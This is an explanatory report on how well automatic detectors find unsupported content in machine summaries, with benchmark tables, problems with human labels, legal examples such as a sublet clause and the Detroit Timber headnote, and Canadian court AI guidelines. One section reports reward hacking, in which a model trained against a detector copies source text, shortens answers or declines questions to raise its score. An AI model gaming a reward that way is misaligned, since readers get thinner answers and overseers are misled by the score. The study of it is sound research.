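These methods add little computation because the network produces the values they use anyway, but most companies that run chatbots don't give users access to those values. Users can instead feed the source and the finished summary through an open model and probe that model. CH-Wang and colleagues did this with smaller and larger versions of Llama 2 and found no significant loss of accuracy. They did not test other model families.

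### Which detectors lead now

SHAM-Bench, a collection of datasets that Huang and Lane published in 2026, includes summaries, translations, answers to questions and other machine-written text. The table shows F1 for finding sentences with unsupported content. The MiniCheck model in the table is a later version with 7 billion parameters. LettuceDetect is a small network trained on RAGTruth, one of the datasets in SHAM-Bench.

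| Detector | All six tasks | All summaries | Summaries by older systems | FaithBench summaries | RAGTruth summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| MiniCheck | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| AlignScore | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

The language-model judge leads across the six tasks and MiniCheck leads narrowly on summaries, but the overall figure for summaries is misleading. More than half of the summaries come from the systems that Maynez and colleagues studied in 2020. Of these, 91% contain a hallucination, so a program that flagged all of them would score above 0.9. The other two datasets consist of summaries by language models. GPT-5-mini is clearly better on FaithBench, and MiniCheck is clearly better on RAGTruth.

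GPT-5-mini is a small model, so a stronger judge may do better. Huang and Lane did not test QAFactEval or any detector that needs access to the summarizer's internal values, so their ranking doesn't show how those methods compare with current judges.

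## How far can the detectors be trusted?

Detectors catch many unsupported statements but miss some, and sometimes most of their flags are false alarms. Their scores can also change when a summary is reworded but its meaning stays the same. These failures are hard to measure because the human labels used to test detectors also contain mistakes.

### How many flags are right?

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summary sentences are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the wrong sentences and passes 90% of the correct ones.

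| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct sentences | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detector has a balanced accuracy of 85%, but only 40 of the 135 sentences it flags (30%) contain errors. Sentences without errors outnumber those with errors 19 to 1, so even a 10% false alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

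A reviewer who reads only the flagged sentences checks 135 instead of 1,000 and can correct 40 of the 50 errors. The other ten are among the 865 sentences the reviewer never reads. If the sentences come from 100 summaries of ten sentences each, up to ten summaries still contain an error. The reviewer may also start dismissing flags too quickly, since seven in ten are false alarms.

Changing the threshold reduces either missed errors or false alarms but increases the other. A setting that catches 95% of errors but passes only 70% of correct sentences would miss two or three errors and flag about 330 sentences. A better summarizer also makes each flag less likely to mark a real error. If only five of the 1,000 sentences were wrong, the original detector would catch four of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

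Most detectors do worse than this imaginary one. Tamber and colleagues compared detectors on four collections of labelled summaries, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 77.4%. A detector that caught 77% of errors and passed 77% of correct sentences would flag about 257 sentences in the example above, and about 39 of those would contain errors.

### Cases on which detectors disagree

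*FaithBench* tests detectors on difficult cases. Its researchers ran five detectors on summaries by ten language models and kept an article only if the detectors disagreed about at least seven of its ten summaries. They then had people label all ten. The first version contains 660 summaries of 66 articles.

Balanced accuracy on these summaries was close to chance. GPT-4 Turbo did best at 57.7%, and GPT-3.5 scored 44.9%. The selection partly explains the low scores, because when detectors disagree about a summary, some of them must be wrong. The results therefore don't show how often detectors fail on ordinary summaries. But the three versions of MiniCheck, which played no part in the selection, scored only 50.5% to 55.0%, so these summaries seem to be hard for other detectors too.

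The scores also depended on how the tests treated borderline cases. The original test counted "questionable" passages as hallucinations and "benign" ones as acceptable. Tamber and colleagues excluded both groups and tested newer judges, the best of which, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 68.8%.

Their own method, FaithJudge, raised o3-mini's score to 84.0%. It gives the model the other nine summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that people marked in them, before the model judges a summary. With this method, o3-mini caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones (87%), close to the rates in the 1,000-sentence example. Giving it more labelled summaries mainly helped it catch more errors.

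This works for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles. A lawyer with a new contract has no labelled summaries of it to give FaithJudge, so 68.8% is a better guide to how o3-mini would perform on hard cases. FaithJudge was also inconsistent on benign hallucinations, passing 50 and flagging 34. A reader who needs to know only what the document says would want it to flag all 84.

### Rewording that changes the score

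A good detector should give two summaries the same score if they mean the same thing. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested this on human-written summaries of science-fiction stories, scientific papers and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways. In six it was told to preserve the meaning, and in the seventh it added an unrelated sentence from the source.

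The judgments averaged almost 11,000 tokens, too long for most of the six detectors, so the researchers found the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and gave the detector each of these along with the sentences around it. They kept the highest score for each summary sentence and averaged these scores over the summary. The table shows average scores for the legal summaries. UniEval is a detector that turns the check into a yes-or-no question.

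| Detector | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Source sentence added | Rewritten with negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, trained version | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Paraphrasing cut AlignScore's average score by more than a quarter, while MiniCheck's barely changed. These averages understate the instability, because rises on some summaries cancel falls on others. When Mujahid and colleagues measured the size of the changes regardless of direction, the legal summaries had the largest score changes of the three groups.

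AlignScore's scores also depended on how much source text it was given as evidence. The original legal summaries averaged 0.36 when the evidence was single source sentences, and 0.64 when each sentence was accompanied by two neighbours on each side. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore give very different results depending on a setting that has nothing to do with the summary.

The large drops in the last column are weaker evidence against the detectors. GPT-4o was supposed to add negations without changing the meaning, as in "not inexpensive" for "expensive", but it often reversed the statement. For example, it changed a statement that certain neural networks "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" into one that they do not. An entailment model found contradictions in 56% of the negated legal sentences, compared with 3% or less for every other kind of rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues expected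 some contradictions because the model checked sentences one at a time, but nobody checked the rewrites by hand. MiniCheck's lower scores for many of these rewrites may therefore be correct.

The study measured only whether scores were stable, and a detector that gave every summary a score of 0.84 would pass that test perfectly. The results therefore can't show how many errors the detectors would catch in a legal summary.

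An earlier study that used short documents, *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024), found that adding an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" raised the scores of several detectors by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an actual error. In an example chosen to show the effect, a similar phrase raised AlignScore's score for a sentence about the PlayStation 4 from 0.33 to 0.76.

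A language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, hardly reacted to such phrases, but it sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it encyclopedia articles altered to state something false. In about 3% of cases, it scored a true summary that contradicted the altered article above a false one that matched it. With unaltered articles, it scored the summary that didn't match the article higher in only 0.2% of cases. Summarizers that silently correct a document have the same weakness. If the judge and the summarizer have both learned the same fact, the judge may accept the summarizer's change.

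### Finding the exact words

Huang and Lane tested how well detectors marked the exact unsupported words in summaries. The table shows the detectors' F1 scores on the three groups of summaries in SHAM-Bench. The first detector is a Llama 2 model trained on other examples from RAGTruth, as LettuceDetect was.

| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Summaries by older systems |
|---|---|---|---|
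| Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The specialized models did well on summaries like those in their training data and much worse on FaithBench. They had learned how common errors were in the training data as well as what errors look like. Few of the words in RAGTruth's summaries are unsupported, and the Llama 2 model trained on them marked too few words elsewhere. Another detector, PsiloQA, marked too many, after training on examples of which 96% contain hallucinations. A firm that buys a detector should therefore test it on a labelled sample of its own summaries before relying on the seller's accuracy figure.

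The scores are low partly because of disagreement about where an error begins and ends. GPT-5-mini found at least part of most labelled passages, but when it marked too much, it included 23 extra words on average. That is close enough for a person who will read the sentence anyway, but a program that deleted every marked word would also delete a lot of correct text.

Huang and Lane blame labelling errors for 64% of the passages that GPT-5-mini missed completely. However, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, sorted these cases, and no expert checked its work. If the two models tend to overlook the same things, GPT-5.4 may have classed some real misses as human mistakes.

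### Are the human labels right?

Wrong labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. If annotators mislabel ten sentences in a test of 100, a perfect detector disagrees with those ten labels and scores 90%. A detector that makes the same ten mistakes scores 100%, although it is right about only 90 sentences. Vague labels have a similar effect, because a detector can gain points by matching the annotators' habits where either answer is defensible.

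Even experts find it hard to identify hallucinations. Most of the eleven annotators for FaithBench specialized in hallucination detection, yet when they worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. It improved greatly only after they discussed the cases.

#### One label for a whole summary

Many datasets have a single label per summary. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* tests whether annotators apply that rule or accept a summary when most of it is right. Five language models judged every sentence separately. The researchers then took the minimum and the average of the verdicts for each summary and compared both with the human labels. For a three-sentence summary with one error, the minimum is 0, which means unfaithful, and the average is 0.67.

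On two of the four datasets, the average of a model's verdicts matched the human labels better than the minimum did for all five models. On the other two, this was true of three of the five. On HaluEval, a collection of 20,000 summaries, the largest model's average had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels, and its minimum had a correlation of 0.39.

Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the minimum completely but the average only a little. To check this, the researchers labelled 492 sentences by hand and showed that the models' error rates were too low to explain the pattern. They also reread 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unsupported.

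Lenient annotation favours detectors that average their scores. SummaC's averaging gave the summary with the invented COVID-19 vaccine approval a score of 0.56, enough to pass. If a lenient annotator had also passed it, the test would count SummaC as correct and a stricter detector that caught the error as wrong.

#### Relabelling the disputed cases

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, relabelled summaries for which the original label and the judgments of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all match. On QAGS-C, a set of 235 news summaries, the new labels raised Gemini's accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on the larger SummEval dataset.

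The size of the improvement is doubtful. Two of the paper's own authors relabelled the summaries after seeing the models' explanations. If they could not agree, a majority vote settled the label, and each model had a vote. They did not recheck summaries where both models agreed with the original label, so any mistake common to all three still counts as a correct answer. Atasoy and colleagues show that many of the old labels are open to challenge, but a fair estimate of the models' accuracy would need reviewers who had not seen the models' answers.

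Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifying the Verifiers* that bad labels had inflated the ranking of one detector, MiniCheck. They collected 1,749 statements from 14 datasets, used language models to pick out 344 suspicious ones, and checked those by hand. They judged 117 of the 1,749 to be mislabelled (6.7%) and 159 to be ambiguous (9.1%). After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous statements, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine detectors. Its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but the score of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 72.7 to 85.4. On the ambiguous statements, MiniCheck had matched the original labels far more often than o1 had.

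The mistakes go in both directions. The annotators in *Averaging Bias* overlooked errors, while Seo and colleagues found many correct statements labelled unsupported. Cleaning reduced the number of examples labelled unsupported in their set from CNN/Daily Mail summaries from 47 to 21.

As detectors improve, bad labels account for more of their apparent errors. *DeepFact* (2026) examined 29 disagreements between its checker and the labels in a dataset of scientific claims. In 12, the evidence supplied did not support the label, and experts could not settle another seven. The experts sided with the checker in four of the remaining ten, leaving six clear mistakes by the checker. But better labels do not make detectors reliable. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, the highest score on the cleaned data without examples in the prompt was 86.0 out of 100.

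### What happens when a summarizer trains against a detector?

Rewarding a model for text that a detector accepts also teaches it to exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose a detector gives too much weight to words that appear in the source and wrongly accepts "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Training would reward that phrase and make similar errors more common. The detector's error rate measured before training would no longer apply, and the same detector could not reveal the problem.

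Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, observed a related effect in models that answer questions from supplied passages. The reward was the share of sentences that MiniCheck found supported. Copied sentences nearly always pass, so this share can be written as

*R* = *s*ₐ + *ρ*(*s*꜀ − *s*ₐ)

where *s*ₐ is the share of the model's own sentences that pass, *s*꜀ the share of copied sentences that pass, and *ρ* the proportion of sentences that are copied. If *s*ₐ is 0.85 and *s*꜀ is 0.97, raising *ρ* from 0.4 to 0.7 lifts the reward from 0.90 to 0.93, though the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

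The table shows what happened to Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on one set of questions.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Questions declined | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
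| The same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the plain reward, the model achieved almost perfect support by copying more and writing very little. Each time a penalty blocked one shortcut, the model learned another. A reader who wants the source's exact words would not mind the copying but would mind losing four-fifths of the answer.

Pham and colleagues got better results by rewarding only supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that added information beyond the question. Across their models and datasets, the error rate of the model's own sentences fell by a median of 38%, according to a separate judge, and the answers contained more supported sentences. To design this reward, they had to know the shortcuts in advance.

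Another defence is to use several detectors. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) trains summarizers only on pairs of summaries that all the chosen detectors rank the same way. This should filter out mistakes peculiar to one detector, but it cannot remove a bias that all of them share, such as one towards copied text.

### Why a support check cannot find an omission

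A support check tests only the statements in the summary, so it cannot detect omissions. Suppose a lease summary correctly gives the rent, the deposit and the length of the term, but omits a clause that lets the landlord end the lease with a month's notice. The source supports all three statements, so the summary gets a perfect score.

Leaving things out can raise a summary's score. If nine of its ten sentences are supported by the source, it scores 90%. Deleting the unsupported sentence raises the score to 100%, and it stays at 100% if eight of the supported sentences are deleted too.

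To find omissions, a program has to start from the source and identify which points the reader needs. QuestEval does part of this, but it also penalizes a summary for leaving out trivial details. A lawyer could instead list the clauses that every lease summary must cover, and a program could check for each one. That would catch a missing termination clause, but not a missing unusual term that nobody thought to list.

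## Why can a small change of wording be costly in a legal document?

The wording of a lease creates rights and duties, whereas a news story only describes events. If a summary of a lease changes one word, it can misstate what someone must or may do. The lease still binds a tenant who relied on an incorrect summary, because the summary has no legal force.

### One clause and three wrong summaries

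Take an ordinary clause from a lease:

"The Tenant may not sublet the premises without the Landlord's prior written consent, which shall not be unreasonably withheld."

To sublet is to rent the premises to someone else while remaining the landlord's tenant. The clause bars the tenant from subletting without the landlord's prior written consent, which the landlord must give unless there is a good reason to refuse. Each summary below is fluent and on the right subject, but changes someone's rights or duties.

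| Summary | What changes | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| "The tenant may not sublet the premises." | A ban with an exception becomes a total ban. The tenant loses the right to sublet with consent. | The tenant goes abroad for six months, pays rent on an empty flat and never asks for consent. |
| "The tenant may sublet only with the landlord's prior written consent." | The landlord's duty to be reasonable disappears. | The landlord refuses without a reason, and the tenant accepts it. |
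| "The tenant may sublet after giving the landlord written notice." | Notice replaces consent. The landlord loses the right to refuse. | The tenant sublets without consent and breaks the lease. |

The total ban is the first seven words of the clause, copied in order. The summary that leaves out the landlord's duty contains nothing false, so a check for unsupported statements would pass it.

A faithful summary would be "The tenant may sublet only with the landlord's prior written consent, which the landlord may not unreasonably withhold," but this is only one word shorter than the 19-word clause. Much legal drafting is this dense, and a program that has to cut it to a third of its length will usually drop something with legal effect. Even replacing "withhold" with the plainer "refuse" could cause trouble, because a landlord who never replies withholds consent without refusing it.

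### Words that carry legal effect

"Shall" and "must" normally impose a duty, while "may" gives permission or a choice. If an insurance policy provides that the insurer "may inspect" a damaged car but the summary has "will inspect", the policyholder could wait for an inspector who has no obligation to come. "Shall" is ambiguous enough that some drafters avoid it, and replacing it with "may" or "must" in a summary can hide an ambiguity that the parties would dispute.

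Legal terms often combine a negation with an exception. Under a common contract term, the seller is not liable for defects unless the buyer reports them within 30 days. Shortening this to "The seller is not liable for defects reported within 30 days" reverses its meaning. A summary can just as easily lose a condition introduced by "if" or "provided that". The phrases "subject to clause 12" and "notwithstanding clause 12" look like legal padding but have opposite effects. The first lets clause 12 prevail in a conflict, and the second overrides it.

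Contracts also give ordinary words special meanings, usually marked by a capital letter. If a lease defines "Premises" as the second floor, a summary that replaces the term with "the building" wrongly extends every right and duty tied to the Premises to the other floors. The definition may be thirty pages from the clause that uses it, and models are weak at combining distant passages.

A time limit needs a starting point as well as a length. Suppose a tenant has 30 days to answer a notice dated 1 March that arrives on 8 March. The deadline is 31 March if the 30 days run from the date of the notice, and 7 April if they run from receipt. A tenant who reads only "30 days" in a summary can't tell which deadline applies.

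### Rulings, remarks and losing arguments

In a judgment, the legal effect of a sentence also depends on its role. In common-law countries such as England, Canada and the United States, lower courts must follow a higher court's holding, its ruling on the question it had to decide. They may find its passing remarks, known as dicta, persuasive, but they need not follow them. A judgment also sets out the arguments of both sides and may include a dissent, in which an outvoted judge explains why they disagree with the majority.

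In a hypothetical appeal about the sublet clause, the landlord refused consent to get a higher rent. The judgment records the landlord's lawyer as arguing that a landlord may refuse consent for any commercial reason. The majority rejects this argument and holds that a refusal made only to raise the rent is unreasonable. It adds that a landlord who never replied would also be acting unreasonably, which is a dictum because this landlord did reply. The dissenting judge agrees with the landlord.

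A summary could then state the losing argument as law: "A landlord may refuse consent for any commercial reason". Because those words are in the document, a detector that looks for the source sentence with the strongest support, as SummaC does, could easily accept the claim.

### A headnote that misstated a case

Lawyers had trouble with inaccurate summaries long before machines began writing them. Published judgments often open with a short summary called a headnote or syllabus. In *United States v. Detroit Timber and Lumber Co.* (1906), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a headnote that misdescribed one of its earlier decisions.

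The case concerned public timberland in Arkansas. The Martin-Alexander company had paid for people to claim tracts of it, and they had agreed beforehand to sell the company the timber. This agreement made the claims wrongful. In January 1901 the Detroit company bought Martin-Alexander's whole business without knowing about it. The government had not yet issued patents, the documents that transfer legal title, for many of the tracts. It issued them, discovered the arrangement and sued, arguing among other things that the Detroit company should account for the timber it had taken.

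The government's lawyers relied on the headnote to *Hawley v. Diller* (1900). According to it, someone who buys from a person with a claim to timberland is not a good-faith buyer unless they buy after the patent is issued. Under that rule, the Detroit company had bought much of its timber too early.

The Court replied that a headnote "is not the work of the court, nor does it state its decision". An official called the Reporter of Decisions writes it to give his own understanding of the case for the convenience of lawyers. The Court acknowledged that some states had a different rule by statute.

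The Court then compared the headnote with the case. In *Hawley*, the government had cancelled the wrongful claim without ever issuing a patent on it, and later issued a patent on a new claim. The decision therefore could not settle what happens when the government does issue a patent on a wrongful claim. In the Detroit company's case, the government had issued patents, and the Court treated each one as taking effect from the date of the original claim, before the company's purchase. The Court called the headnote "a misinterpretation of the scope of the decision" and found that the company had bought in good faith.

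The headnote's error was small. Three pages before rejecting the headnote, the Court summarized *Hawley* in one sentence that was nearly identical to it but lacked the "unless" clause about patents. The headnote got the subject and the kind of buyer right, but it seemed to cover a question that was not at issue in *Hawley*.

Wagner (2013), who was the Court's Reporter of Decisions, explains in *How Not to Write a Syllabus* that every syllabus now carries a notice that it is not part of the opinion. The office of the justice who wrote the majority opinion also approves the syllabus before publication. Authors rarely check machine summaries of their work in this way.

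John Chandler Bancroft Davis, who wrote the *Hawley* headnote, had also written a more famous one for *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886). It states that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws, but the opinion does not address the question. The Chief Justice had told the lawyers before argument that all the judges held this view. When Davis wrote to him to check the wording, the Chief Justice let Davis decide whether to report it. Later decisions, including Supreme Court decisions of 1889 and 1978, cited the case as authority for the rule.

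Davis's headnote contained an extrinsic addition, by the definitions used for machine summaries. The addition was true, since the judges did hold that view, but the headnote still misreported the decision by presenting something said before the argument as part of what the court had decided. This is a strong reason to reject even true additions in legal summaries.

### Why readers miss a fluent error

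People read a summary so that they don't have to read the source. According to Wagner, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg believed that the syllabus is often all that busy judges and lawyers have time to read about a case. Readers who skip the source can judge a summary only by whether it makes sense. They can catch some errors this way, such as the claim in an early neural summary that Nigeria's new government was confident of destabilizing the economy.

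The three wrong summaries of the sublet clause give no such warning, because some leases do ban subletting, some leave consent entirely to the landlord, and a lease could require only notice. Experience can make the error harder to notice. If a lease contains an unusual term and the summary substitutes the usual one, an experienced lawyer will find the summary more believable than the lease. Pretraining also makes a language model more likely to make this substitution.

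A garbled sentence at least sends the reader back to the document. Fluent writing removes that prompt without making the sentence more accurate.

Some errors are also never discovered. If a tenant wrongly believes that the lease forbids subletting, they won't ask for consent, so the landlord never gets a chance to correct the mistake. A tenant who thinks they only need to give notice will find out when the landlord objects, but by then they have already broken the lease.

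### Invented citations and misstated documents

The best-known AI errors in law are citations of cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted cases and quotations that ChatGPT invented. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) describes a newspaper report that a Quebec decision cited nonexistent case law, which raised the possibility that the judge had used AI.

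Invented citations and misstated summaries need different checks. Anyone with a legal database can find out that a case doesn't exist, often within a minute and without understanding the law involved. When the document is real but the summary is wrong, the same search succeeds and may give the reader false confidence. Only someone who reads the relevant passage and knows what else in the document affects it will see the error. The citation used by the government's lawyers in *Detroit Timber* would have passed any citation check, because *Hawley v. Diller* was a real case and the headnote did accompany it.

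### Judging claims by legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that invented cases are only the simplest kind of legal hallucination. They propose to judge a legal answer by "warrant", meaning whether the law cited actually licenses each claim. They write this as a relation *W*(*c*, *a*, *k*) between a claim *c*, an authority *a* such as a statute or judgment, and a legal context *k*, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. A claim has warrant if its authority meets five conditions:

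- It exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies in this context.
- It is current on the relevant date.
- It has the legal status that the answer gives it.

In their main example, someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A program answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule does set a 30-day limit for civil appeals, but the next provision, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who consulted the program on day 35 might give up on appealing with 25 days left.

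This answer would pass a test that checks whether the citation exists and is on the right topic, and it might pass one that compares only the cited sentence with the cited rule. It fails the warrant test because the rule does not apply to these facts. The warrant test also has a category for mistakes of status, such as presenting dicta or a dissent as controlling law, which would cover the landlord's losing argument.

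Taranukhin and Shwartz limit the test to "consequential" claims, those whose truth or falsity could plausibly change what the user does, such as a statement about a deadline, a right or a duty. An annotator then labels how well the authority supports each claim. "Partial support", for instance, means that the source supports only a narrower claim or one of the required conditions.

The evidence for the proposal is still thin. The researchers wrote six questions and three answers to each by hand, then labelled 42 pairs of claims and authorities. They designed some of the answers to cite real, relevant law that did not fully support them, so citation checks unsurprisingly missed the problem. The exercise shows that annotators can apply the labels, but not how often real systems make these mistakes. The method also requires a lot of expert work, which Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate at 125 to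 250 hours for a test with 250 questions. They accept that the case for the proposal would be weaker if the extra labels rarely changed how systems rank.

They also suggest that summaries may need lighter records than advice on deadlines. With a lease, several of the conditions are easy to meet, because the user has supplied the document and usually knows whether it is in force. The main remaining question is whether the lease supports the summary. "The tenant may not sublet the premises" would get the label "partial support", since the lease bans subletting only without consent. The version with written notice would fail outright. But "only with the landlord's prior written consent" is accurate but incomplete, so a claim-by-claim test would probably pass it and miss the omission of the landlord's duty. With judgments, the condition about status matters more, and simply comparing texts does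 not check it.

### What courts allow

In September 2026, Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts adopted common guidelines on judges' use of generative AI. One aim is to keep the human element in judging (Carolino, 2026, *Quebec courts announce common guidelines for judges’ use of generative AI*). CFJC Today reports that judges may use these tools to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do some administrative work, and to locate information within specified sources. They may not use them to analyze facts, assess evidence or formulate the reasons for a decision. Judges must independently verify all output and remain responsible for every error.

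Summaries do not fit neatly into either the permitted or the forbidden uses. A program that finds every mention of a date in a transcript is locating information, but one that summarizes the transcript also selects the facts that matter. Under the guidelines, judges may not use AI to interpret the relevance of facts. On that wording, a machine summary of contested evidence looks hard to justify, while a summary of an earlier judgment is a less clear case. Checking a summary also takes up much of the time saved, because a judge has to read the source to be sure that the summary omits nothing important.

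In *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026), the lawyer Dmitry Shniger objects that the guidelines list prohibitions without telling judges how to use the technology properly. The headline is overstated, since the guidelines do name some permitted tasks, but such a list gives judges little help with a borderline task like summarizing.

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federal judiciary, has become more encouraging of judges' use of AI. Its first guidelines, *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), open with a preamble headed "No delegation of judicial decision-making". Eleven courts said the Council's principles had shaped their judges' approach, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*. *Canadian Judicial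 Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the second edition, released on 20 October 2026, encourages judges to use AI in ways consistent with judicial principles and has an appendix with examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses.

Under the new edition, individual judges will not usually have to disclose that they used AI, just as they do not usually disclose help from a law clerk. But courts must be open about which tools they use and what safeguards apply. A party to a case may know that a court has approved a summarizing tool without knowing whether the judge used it on their documents. That party has no particular reason to look for a misreading, so catching one depends largely on the judge.

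Lawyers and litigants face separate rules. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *New Practice Directions on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover civil, family and criminal cases. The Federal Court expects a declaration in the first paragraph of any document prepared for litigation that contains AI-generated content, according to ACTL's *Canadian Guidelines Regarding Trial Lawyers Use of AI* (2026), a collection of such rules. The judge and the other side then know that AI contributed to the document, but they still have to check whether a sentence about a contract matches the contract.

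## How often are machine summaries of legal and medical documents wrong?

Recent language models leave out much of what experts include in summaries of lawsuits. In a large study of clinical notes, 1.5% of sentences contained something the consultation did not support. At that rate, about a third of the notes could contain an error. People also make mistakes in summaries, and four AI tools outscored lawyers in a 2025 comparison.

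### Summaries of whole lawsuits

In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarize 100 US civil rights cases, most of them from 2025. The documents in each case totaled roughly 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The 14 documents in one case were together about as long as five novels. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a website that collects such documents, also publishes a summary of each case, which takes a legal expert one to four hours to write.

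The researchers compared the models' summaries with the experts' using a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties, the court's rulings and the terms of any settlement. The models saw the checklist in their instructions. The scoring has three steps:

1. A language model lists the values that each summary gives for every item. An item such as "parties" usually has several values.
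2. It matches the values in the two lists. For items with only one value, a partial match counts as half.
3. Precision is the share of the model's values that match the expert's. Recall is the share of the expert's values that the model's summary matches.

Suppose an expert's summary contains ten values and a model's contains eight, six of which match. The precision is 6/8, or 75%, and the recall is 6/10, or 60%.

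| Model | Precision | Recall | Recall on the shortest cases | Recall on the longest cases | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6% | 55.3% | 63.6% | 47.9% | 476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% | 50.7% | 559 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.6% | 53.5% | 63.3% | 41.9% | 695 |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 58.1% | 62.6% | 50.7% | 943 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.3% | 49.4% | 57.5% | 39.8% | 712 |
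| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 37.8% | 50.2% | 24.1% | 270 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best combined score, but its summaries left out almost half of what the experts included. All 12 models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared, so current models may do better.

Gemini's precision of 66.6% measures agreement with the expert's summary, not with the case documents. A real ruling that the expert left out lowers the score as much as an invented one, so the figure does not mean that a third of Gemini's statements were false.

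Dou and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to omit facts than to hallucinate, because ten of the 12 had higher precision than recall. But in any one case, precision exceeds recall whenever the model's summary contains fewer values than the expert's, since each match counts towards both figures. The gap therefore mostly shows that the models reported fewer facts. GPT-5 wrote the longest summaries, and its recall was higher than its precision. The low recall is still good evidence of omission, but the test doesn't count hallucinations.

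Most models did worse on longer cases because their recall fell, while precision usually held steady or rose. The experts' summaries averaged 470 words for the shortest cases and 1,339 for the longest, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's grew only from 405 to 560. Some models also couldn't process the longest cases in full, so the researchers cut text from the end of each document. Gemini could process every case in full, but its recall still fell by almost 16 points.

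Omissions varied widely by type of information. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 for filing dates but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on three items about settlements. These settlement scores are rough because only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, but a reader who wants to know how a lawsuit ended needs this information. It usually appears near the end of the documents, and it isn't repeated elsewhere.

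The researchers also had models read the documents in pieces of 16,000 tokens and fill in the checklist as they went. Recall was 28 points higher on average than in the summaries by the top five models, and 37 points higher for settlements. Recall was higher partly because a checklist can be longer than a summary. The method also introduced new errors, because a wrong value from an early piece often stayed on the list.

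Some of the lost points in the main test come from errors by the scoring program. Its lists of the values in a summary scored 69 out of 100 when compared with human annotators' lists, while the annotators' lists scored 84 when compared with each other. Even an excellent summary would therefore score well below 100%.

#### Errors in summaries of single judgments

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests whether language models can detect faulty summaries of Korean judgments. In one case, the Supreme Court held that a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions, rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. One model, A.X 3.1 Light, accepted a summary that said the Supreme Court agreed with the appeal court and treated capacity as something like a fixed IQ threshold. Another, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted a summary that gave the right conclusion but left out the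 Supreme Court's response to the appeal court and the evidence for its finding.

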